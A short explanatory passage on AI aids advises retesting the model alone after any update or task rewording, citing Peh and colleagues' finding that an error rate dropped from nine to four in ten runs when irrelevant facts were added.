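A software update can change the errors an aid makes. Peh and colleagues recommend testing the AI alone again after any change to the model or the wording of a task. In one of their tasks, the model made a particular mistake in nine in ten runs, but only four in ten after the addition of six facts that did not affect the human's work. After an update, the unit should start a new reliability count and repeat the planted-error test before relying on the old results.
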